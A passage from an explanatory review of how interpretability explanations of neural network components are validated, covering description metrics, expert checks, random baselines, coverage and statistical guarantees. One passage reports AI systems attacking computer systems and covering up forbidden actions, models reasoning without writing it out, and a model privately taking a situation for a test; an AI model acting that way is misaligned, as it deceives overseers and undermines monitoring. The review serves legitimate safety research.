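Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing texts. The program picks texts with the highest activations and texts from lower ranges. A language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each text, and the program discards the texts rated partly present. The "belt" description did well on this test because texts that use the idiom also contain the word.

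Purity uses the same ratings to check whether anything outside the description also activates the component strongly. The program ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each text that fits the description, it calculates what share of the texts up to and including that one fit. Purity is the average of these shares. Suppose 2 of 100 texts fit, and they rank third and fourth. Each has a higher activation than 96 of the 98 texts that don't fit, so responsiveness is 2 · 96/98 − 1 = 0.96. Purity is only (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42, because the two texts with the highest activations don't fit. A polysemantic feature with an incomplete description can therefore have high responsiveness and low purity.

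Faithfulness is a steering test. The model continues random texts with the component at several strengths, and a language model judges how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the component is set to zero, and R_best is the highest share at any steering strength. If steering raises the share from 10% to 28%, the score is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. A component that suppresses a concept can score near zero even if its description is accurate.

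Clarity is a rescaled AUC of the kind that failed the missing-labels test, so a description that is too narrow can still score high. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) agree in *Semantic Regexes* that slightly narrow descriptions can still score well on clarity, and they expect the same of slightly broad ones on responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues give an example of a very broad description that scored badly on both responsiveness and purity. A broad description's score probably depends on how many weakly activating texts in the sample fit it.

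### Where low scores come from

Puri and colleagues mostly tested 1,000 random components from one layer at a time. The table gives average scores for descriptions they generated from activating examples in Gemma-2-2B.

| Components and writer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
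| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, GPT-4o as writer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Llama-3.2-1B as writer | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons, but their descriptions were less often precise enough to activate them. A larger dictionary made this worse, which the team attributes to finer distinctions that are harder to put into words. Some low scores came from poorly written descriptions, as the results for the small Llama model show, while others came from the components themselves. Layer 12 had the lowest purity of the four neuron layers, 0.43, and many of the 50 components the researchers inspected there by hand were highly polysemantic.

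Faithfulness depended more on the kind of evidence given to the writer than on the amount. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 50 improved the clarity of SAE descriptions only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, and left faithfulness unchanged. Describing features by the words they promote gave higher faithfulness than the team's own descriptions (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 versus 0.57).

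Selecting descriptions by one score can also make another worse. Some earlier methods score a description by simulation, in which a language model predicts activations from the description and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. When Puri and colleagues selected the top tenth of one set of descriptions by this score, those descriptions had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole set, but lower purity.

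### Language models as writers and judges

In many of these tests, language models both write the description and judge which texts fit it. The activations still come from the network under study, so a test can detect that a feature labelled "legal citations" does not activate on legal citations. But the judging model determines what counts as a legal citation and often generates the test texts too. If the feature responds only to American citations, and the model that labelled it "legal citations" then generates only American examples, the test will not reveal that the label is too broad.

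The choice of judge matters even without this problem. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating in 88.6% of all cases, but in only 44.8% of those where GPT-4o had rated the concept as partly present. Even perfect agreement between two language models would not show that their ratings are correct.

Judges may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then judged the answers. Models tended to rank their own answers higher than outside judges did, with or without a grading rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly weakened this preference. The paper recommends panels of judges from different model families. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so a fair measurement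 of bias has to subtract a trusted judgement of quality. No such judgement exists for most components, because nobody knows the right description.

A judge usually scores a description by using it to sort texts rather than by grading its prose. The developers of DECODE, a program for diagnosing failed explanations, argue that this reduces self-preference. However, sorting does not remove a misunderstanding that the writer and judge share, as in the example of American citations.

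### DECODE: sorting failures by cause

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, bring people back into the process and use several models to write the descriptions. They studied all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every feature, and the program scored each description in three ways:

- Detection measures whether Llama can use the description to tell activating texts from others.
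- Fuzzing measures whether Llama can tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones.
- The embedding score compares the description with the texts numerically, without a language model as judge.

The program also groups similar phrases from the three descriptions to show where the writers agree. An expert then works through three stages. In the first, the expert looks for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description could look fine, and the fault appeared only when the expert compared the two. In the second stage, the expert reads activating texts and decides whether the descriptions match them. In the third, the expert decides whether a failed description missed a pattern in the wording, missed the context,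 or had no clear pattern to describe.

Three experts did this independently, each in about two hours. Each assigned final categories by hand to between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Missed wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
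| Missed context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| No coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

All three sets of results indicate that the SAE causes most failures. If that is right, better prompts for the writers would help few of the failed features, and the developer should retrain the SAE instead.

The percentages are less reliable than their agreement suggests, because more than 99% of the labels come from the classifiers. To check the labels, one of the researchers labelled 233 features, using labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8 as a guide. Kim and colleagues compared the results by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories so rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features include many difficult ones, so the classifiers may do better on the others. Combining all three experts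 gave 0.62, but every feature in this check had at least one hand-made label, so that score is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 16,151 features.

People were still much better than automatic scores at recognising features without a pattern. A version that used only score thresholds found 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. Individual experts, helped by their classifiers, found 67–87%. But "no coherent pattern" means nobody saw one in the feature's 20 activating texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their outputs, or with several meanings, might need their own category. For example, the neuron for "John" could look incoherent to someone who saw only texts about passwords and the Gospels.

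### Random networks

A description can be accurate even if the component reflects nothing the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

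The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in the smallest. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new list of random numbers, so the test could produce low scores.

A random network can score well because it still receives orderly input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and only a few entries of z are not zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

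Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are still active. An SAE may therefore find a feature for the word "wheel" in a network that has learned nothing, and the label "wheel" will be correct. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much of the result comes from structure in the input and how much from the random layers.

A simple measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the features in the control experiment had high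 entropy throughout. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and restricted the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. One version kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. A second let them move, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third fixed the weights that determine what activates each feature.

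The second version, whose dictionary is close to random, nearly matched ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Chance is 0.5, so it achieved almost all of their improvement over chance. When a single feature had to identify a concept such as a text's sentiment, it scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. For editing facts, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language, it scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

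"Close to random" needs some care, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so the restricted feature can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, random directions almost never come that close. The weights that determine what activates the feature were also free to learn. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and one type of SAE captured 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%. The benchmarks therefore do detect some learning, but they barely distinguish a moderately restricted dictionary from a fully trained one.

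Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. An examiner can use the restricted versions as a baseline and report how much a new SAE outperforms them.

### Counterexamples and revision

One way to address these problems is to test descriptions on inputs chosen to disprove them, because ordinary held-out data may not be enough. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish could respond to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but the neuron's effect may be correct if it responds to men. No amount of similar text can distinguish these possibilities. The test needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man with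 another job.

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't, so a feature may only respond to cue words. Ma and colleagues insert tokens into texts to see what activates the feature, and use a language model to look for counterexamples. For example, if adding "therefore" to a shopping list activated a supposed reasoning feature, the label would be wrong or at least too broad.

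Another test checks whether the description also fits unrelated features, a problem Lamsiyah and colleagues call descriptive collision. A label such as "technical terms" might predict one feature's activations quite well but also those of 50 others, so it would not help an examiner find the right feature.

A failed test can also improve the description. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes descriptions, another writes texts to test them, a third analyses the measured activations, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each description. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* breaks each description into components and explores revisions as branches of a tree. This lets the description of a polysemantic feature include several meanings, so a counterexample does not necessarily invalidate the whole description.

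As with DAFI's revised descriptions, the final version needs a test on fresh inputs, preferably from a different writer. Testing many features at once also produces false approvals. If none of 16,384 features had any effect, a test with a 5% error rate would still approve about 819. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses repeated ablations to test each feature and limits the expected share of approvals that are false, even if the examiner stops early.

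### Human checks

Human experts can check explanations independently of the language models that write and judge them, but they can also adopt the models' mistakes. Before reading the activating texts, one of DECODE's three experts read the phrases on which the three language models agreed, and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two formed their own ideas first and did not have this problem. Their agreement with one another was moderate to substantial, and they differed mainly in how readily they called a feature incoherent. It therefore makes sense to hide the descriptions from reviewers at first and send borderline cases to a second person.

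The form of a description also affects how easily people can check it. Boggust and colleagues write descriptions in a small formal language, in which `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` means a political title followed by a surname. These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one common method, and scored about as well on automatic tests. In a user study, they helped people predict what a feature responds to. They are also easier to refute, since a single activation on "the senator's office" would contradict the example above.

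Time is the main limit on human checking. At the pace of DECODE's experts, one person would need several weeks of full-time work to inspect all 16,384 features of a single SAE, and models have many layers.

### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to apply it where the right answer is known. Last-layer neurons in a real network meet this condition, but they are the easy case, and synthetic tests can be much harder.

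Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, every SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so they could not be ranked by this measure. But three of the types found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

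TopK found 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so the result depends heavily on the test's assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar case from another synthetic study, where TopK found 98.4% of the true features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Real features also tend to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues' main test leaves out. Failure on artificial data is a reason to doubt a method, but success there does not show that the method works on a language model.

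Tests with known answers can expose bad benchmarks as well as bad SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The audit checked how much scores vary when the same SAE is retested, whether they track the truth on synthetic data, and whether they distinguish stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks. One was the Spurious Correlation Removal metric, which targets a property many validators would like to measure.

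A test with a known answer can also measure what a method leaves out. In the toy ox network, correct labels for h1, h2 and h3 would get a perfect score even if h4 had no label, but the network's builder would notice the omission.

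## How much of a network the methods cover

The builder of the toy ox network would notice the missing label because there are only four components to check. In a real network, somebody has to keep count. Dreyer and colleagues conclude from their SemanticLens audits that fairness and safety require understanding every part of a model. An examiner could measure progress towards that in at least four ways:

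- the share of components that somebody has observed on a set of inputs
- the share that have an explanation which passed a test on other inputs
- the share of the output that comes from explained components
- the share of combinations of components whose joint effect somebody has measured

Suppose the examiner of the ox network has observed all four components and has tested explanations for h1, h2 and h3. The first figure is then 100% and the second is 75%. For the third, the examiner can add up relevance scores without their signs:

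explained share = Σ |Rⱼ| over explained components / Σ |Rⱼ| over all components

For any picture without the tag, h4 contributes nothing and the explained share is 100%. For the picture with horns, a wheel and the tag, the contributions are 3, 1, 0 and −5, so the explained share is 4/9, or 44%. With an SAE, the denominator also includes the reconstruction error. The fourth figure is 0% because the examiner has not ablated any of the six pairs together.

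### Pairs and larger groups

A set of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 form 2,096,128 pairs. They also form about 1.43 billion groups of three. Groups of three can matter, as the ox audit showed with pictures of a person, a cart and palm trees together.

An examiner can save work by testing only components that are active together. The SAEs in the CLIP study keep 64 features per picture, which gives 2,016 pairs to test, but another picture may activate different pairs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) notes that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Most such pairs are probably harmless, but some may matter on inputs that were not among those tokens.

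Nor can an examiner simply add up the components' single effects, which were a poor guide to Shah and colleagues' joint ablations.

### The figures so far

Each figure below measures one kind of coverage. The figures come from different networks, so multiplying them into a total would be meaningless.

| Kind of coverage | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components examined | CLIP's SAE features that were active on at least 20 pictures | 17,455 of 30,000 (58%) |
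| Components examined | Channels in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, compared with all its convolution filters | 2,048 to 22,720 (9%) |
| Tested explanations | Transcoder features with a WeightLens description that passed its check | 25–59% |
| Tested explanations | SAE features that DECODE's experts and their classifiers called well explained | 45–51% |
| Output accounted for | Test prompts on which the 18-layer replacement model predicted the original's next token | 50% |
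| Combinations | Variation in the effects of joint ablations that COAR predicted | 42% |

The CLIP study left out 12,545 features because they were active too rarely to measure their clarity meaningfully. This is statistically sensible but awkward for validation, because it is likely to exclude features that respond to rare artefacts. Most of the remaining 17,455 features had low clarity. The SAE also covered only one list of numbers per picture, taken after the last transformer block. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss what happens in earlier layers.

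SemanticLens audits also concentrate on the penultimate layer, which makes sense because everything that affects such a classifier's answer has to pass through it. But a neuron there combines a lot of earlier evidence, and its label may describe only part of that evidence. For example, the team followed the "long fur" neuron's connections back and found that it depended on grass.

Components that encode unexpected concepts tend to stay unlabelled, because the labels come from a list of concepts that somebody expected. Three neurons relevant to "ox" matched nothing on the list for that class. When the team looked at their examples, the neurons turned out to respond to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They were also highly relevant to other classes. The one for Indian people mattered for "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for watermarks mattered for "bulletproof vest" and "Lakeland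 Terrier". An audit that counted only labelled neurons could have reported high coverage and missed all three.

The methods leave many more components unlabelled in some networks than in others. In VGG-16, many components matched neither the valid nor the spurious concepts, which the team attributes to polysemantic and very abstract neurons. Components in better-performing networks with more neurons per layer generally matched valid concepts more closely.

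### What an SAE's error costs

An SAE's error is easy to measure in one sense. The examiner replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and records how much the loss rises. The loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right next token, with natural logarithms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has figures for nine models:

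| Model | Original loss | Rise with SAE | Rise as a share of the loss | Rise with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 3.9% | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.0% | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.4% | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 3.3% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 4.6% | 0.065 |
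| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 2.9% | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.8% | 0.078 |

When cross-entropy loss rises by c nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token is multiplied by e^(−c). This probability falls by about 8% for Gemma-2-9B and about 21% for Pythia-6.9B.

The bypass version takes out the direction along which activations vary most before they enter the SAE, then adds it back afterwards. This reduces the error by 44% for Qwen and by less than 11% for every other model. So a good part of Qwen's error came from one direction that the SAE handled badly, and doesn't necessarily mean that dozens of concepts were missing.

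These figures are averages, so they can hide large errors that matter for validation. A rise of 0.08 could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or unchanged predictions on 99 tokens out of 100 and a rise of 8 on the last one, making the right token about 3,000 times less likely there. An examiner would want to know which tokens are predicted worse, especially if they are the unusual ones. Errors can also compound when a dictionary stands in for every layer at once, as in the replacement model that agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts.

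### How often a circuit diagram is enough

Attribution graphs keep the error as separate nodes, so they show where the explanation is incomplete. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the 2025 companion to *Circuit Tracing*, reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure is hard to compare with later work.

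Later improvements address the narrower problem that two features in a graph can look alike but do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. When Claude answers that grass is green, two active features have similar activating texts and promote similar words, but only one of them changes the answer (to "Red") when inhibited. The other connects to later features for colour codes, and inhibiting it changes Claude's answer to a question about the hex value of green.

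The team then tested whether such connections help in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would score 0.5.

| Evidence given for each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
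| Activating texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating texts alone, the ranking was close to chance. Adding the later features helped, but 0.355 is still a poor score, and ten groups is a small test. Me-too labels are therefore a concern for anyone counting explained components, because an examiner may have an accurate label for every feature in a group without knowing which one produces the answer.

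### Inspecting the most relevant components

When coverage is incomplete, researchers can rank components by relevance, inspect the highest-ranked ones, and flag any that have no explanation. SemanticLens does this by dropping components below a relevance threshold and asking a person to look at any remaining ones that match neither list of concepts. The three neurons behind "ox" show that flagging can work.

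Influential components are often easier to explain, which also helps. This held for CLIP's features, and Tigges and colleagues found something similar for neurons in a language model. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and descriptions also predicted these activations best.

However, low-ranked components can together hold a large share of the relevance. The ox audit used a threshold of 2.8%. Suppose all the relevance on a picture is positive and adds up to 100%. If ten components hold 3% each, the other 2,038 together hold 70%, even though each may be far below the threshold.

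How much this matters depends on whether the weak contributions have the same sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 components each change a score by 0.005. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.005 × √2000 = 0.22. If the signs are all the same, it is 10. A spurious feature that affects the whole picture, such as a red tint, could plausibly shift many contributions in the same direction. Something like this may have happened in the melanoma model, which stayed sensitive to red skin after the team pruned 40 components with artefact labels.

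Facts in language models also seem to be spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an examiner could still interpret them, but no single neuron would stand out as the one storing the fact.

The best evidence that weak components can be ignored comes from removing them together. When Tigges and colleagues dropped the weakest 92.2% of activations, the loss rose by about as much as it does with an SAE for Gemma. But they selected the weakest activations separately for each token, so a neuron dropped on one token could be among the strongest on another. The test therefore doesn't identify a fixed 92.2% of neurons that an examiner can leave unexplained. It also measured the average loss over ordinary text. An equivalent test for the melanoma model would ablate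 all the low-ranked components together on pictures with red skin and check whether the answer changes, which takes only a few extra runs.

### Giving up the complete account

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, measuring its progress empirically.

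Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying what models do at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency:

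- Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to a particular act, often soon after it happened.

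These would be good reasons to change course even if complete decomposition were possible in the long run, so the decision is weaker evidence against that possibility than it may seem.

Part of the alternative is to translate a model's activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy describes an activation in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so in its output, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

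A description like this covers a whole activation at once, without a list of components. It is less useful for a component-level audit because it does not identify which neuron to remove. Training rewards text that the second network can use, but does not explicitly reward it for being true or understandable. In principle, the second network could rely on phrases that mean something else to a reader. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

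For a narrow task, a full dictionary may not be the best tool. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the average difference taken directly from activations scored 84.5, while steering with a difference computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

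### The case for continuing

Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks has improved. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The recent estimate for neuron poles is 90%, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The two figures come from different measures and different models, so comparing them exaggerates the change. A more concrete example is Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1, which Cammarata claims to mostly understand from beginning to end.

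AI agents may also make it practical to examine every component. Those used by Tigges and colleagues could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An agent can therefore test inputs outside the probing dataset, which could reveal a component like h4 that would otherwise escape notice.

Large networks remain difficult to cover. In the Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Cammarata estimated that 2–4% of poles in a different model had no explanation. If the same were true of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token, between 5,700 and 11,400 unexplained neurons would take part in every prediction. Those neurons might do nothing important, but an examiner would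 have to show that.

Labeling every component would still leave the connections between them unexplained. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of features would be subject to interference, the accidental strong connections that make weights misleading to read. They hope to identify and remove these connections, which would leave a sparser network that people could read more like a program. To study the problem in a complete model, they trained a single-layer transformer. They score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

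## What can be guaranteed

An examiner can calculate how far the test score of a component's label may be from its true value. The score comes from a limited sample of probing inputs, so a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on this error that holds for every label on a list at once.

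### The error in a label's score

Their theorem needs a finite list of concepts and probing inputs drawn independently from the distribution that the claim is about. To measure accuracy, the examiner first turns the neuron's activations into yes or no, for instance by counting the top 5% as active. A label's accuracy is then the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. For one label and n inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of an error of r or more:

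P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ r) ≤ 2e^(−2nr²)

An examiner who picks the best of many labels has many chances to be misled by luck. The theorem allows for this with a union bound, which divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among the |C| concepts on the list. Solving for r gives

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r = √(10.6/20,000) = 0.023. The examiner can be 95% confident that every label's measured accuracy is within 0.023 of its true accuracy. The label with the best measured accuracy is then at most 2r, or 0.046, less accurate than the best label on the list. The number of labels has little effect on r because it is inside a logarithm. To cover 2,048 neurons at once, the examiner also divides δ by 2,048, which raises r only to 0.030.

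These errors are small, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 inputs, its label has an accuracy of 99.9% for a neuron that never activates. If a neuron is active on 1% of inputs, a perfect label has an accuracy of 100%, and a completely wrong label, for an equally rare concept that never occurs on those inputs, still has an accuracy of 98%. This difference is smaller than the margin of error.

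More informative measures use fewer of the inputs. One is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, which Yan and colleagues call recall, although the same three researchers called it "precision" in their earlier comparison of 19 studies. The formula for r is the same, but n now counts only the inputs that contain the concept. With 10 such inputs, r = √(10.6/20) = 0.73, so a measured recall of 0.5 would be compatible with any true value from 0 to 1. Reducing r to 0.05 takes about 2,120 inputs with the concept. If the concept occurs once in a thousand pictures, the examiner needs about 2.1 million pictures, or a separate collection that shows the concept as it normally appears.

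For IoU, n is the number of inputs where the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With 500 such inputs, r is 0.10, more than twice the IoU of 0.04 that Network Dissection requires for a label. The comparison is rough because Network Dissection counts positions within images, and neighbouring positions are not independent.

The theorem covers similarity only on the sampled distribution. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. If markings and opacity always occur together in the probing scans, both labels get the same score and the bound holds for both. The wrong label fails only on scans from another hospital. When a model such as CLIP supplies the concept labels, the bound applies to similarity with those labels, including any that are wrong. Even a perfect similarity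 score would not show that the network uses the neuron.

### Sets of candidate labels

An examiner can also report several possible labels for a neuron instead of one. In Yan and colleagues' Bootstrap Explanation method, a program creates 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, until each is as large as the original. It labels the neuron on each dataset and counts how often it chooses each label. Starting with the most frequent label, it adds labels to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 datasets.

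In ResNet-50, Network Dissection's most frequent label was chosen in 79% of the runs on average, compared with 67% for CLIP-Dissect. On average, 2.1 labels accounted for 90% of the runs with Network Dissection, and 3.1 with CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection was more stable on a vision transformer, where its most frequent label was chosen in 91% of the runs. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, that label was chosen in only 28%, and it took seven labels to account for 90% of the runs. Repeating the runs adds a modest amount of computation, because the program calculates the activations only once. In one test, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took about 30% longer than a single run.

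These sets are useful for showing which labels are unstable. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other concept's by some margin Δ. For a 1% chance of error per run, with accuracy as the measure and the same 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, Δ has to be about 0.049. A neuron and concepts that are each active on 1% of inputs can't meet this requirement, because the largest possible margin between them is 0.02.

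The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent draws from the underlying distribution, but they all resample one dataset. If hospital markings coincide with lung opacity in that dataset, they coincide in every resample, and all 100 runs can produce the same wrong label. The theorem's formula differs between the main text and the appendix, and the appendix version can't be right because its guarantee gets weaker as each run gets more reliable.

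Stability can be guaranteed for circuits too. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of example inputs for a concept, such as pictures of crocodiles. It repeatedly deletes a random part of the set, runs an existing circuit-finding method on what remains, and records how often each component appears in the circuit. It keeps components that appear in nearly all runs, excludes those that almost never appear, and makes no decision about the rest.

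Suppose that each run deletes every picture with probability 0.9, and that a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If somebody changes five of the pictures, a run deletes all five changed pictures with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and in that case the change makes no difference. The frequency can therefore fall by at most 0.41, so the component still appears in more than half of the runs. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

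r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required frequency, 0.95 in the example. The program estimates the frequencies from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

For "African crocodile", the method kept neurons for teeth and left out an unstable one for birds. Anani and colleagues also found that the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and up to 56% more accurate, including on pictures unlike those used to find the circuits. But the guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, so if every crocodile picture showed water, a water neuron could appear in every run.

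### Several explanations for one behaviour

Several explanations can remain possible even when results are stable. For example, the function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then output true if the first is true and the second is false. Another network could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output true if either is true. Both networks produce the same outputs, but only the first has a component for "A and B".

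In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such alternatives within a single trained network. The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough for them to test every possible circuit. For each circuit, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

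They also worked in the other direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where its activations behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

When the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

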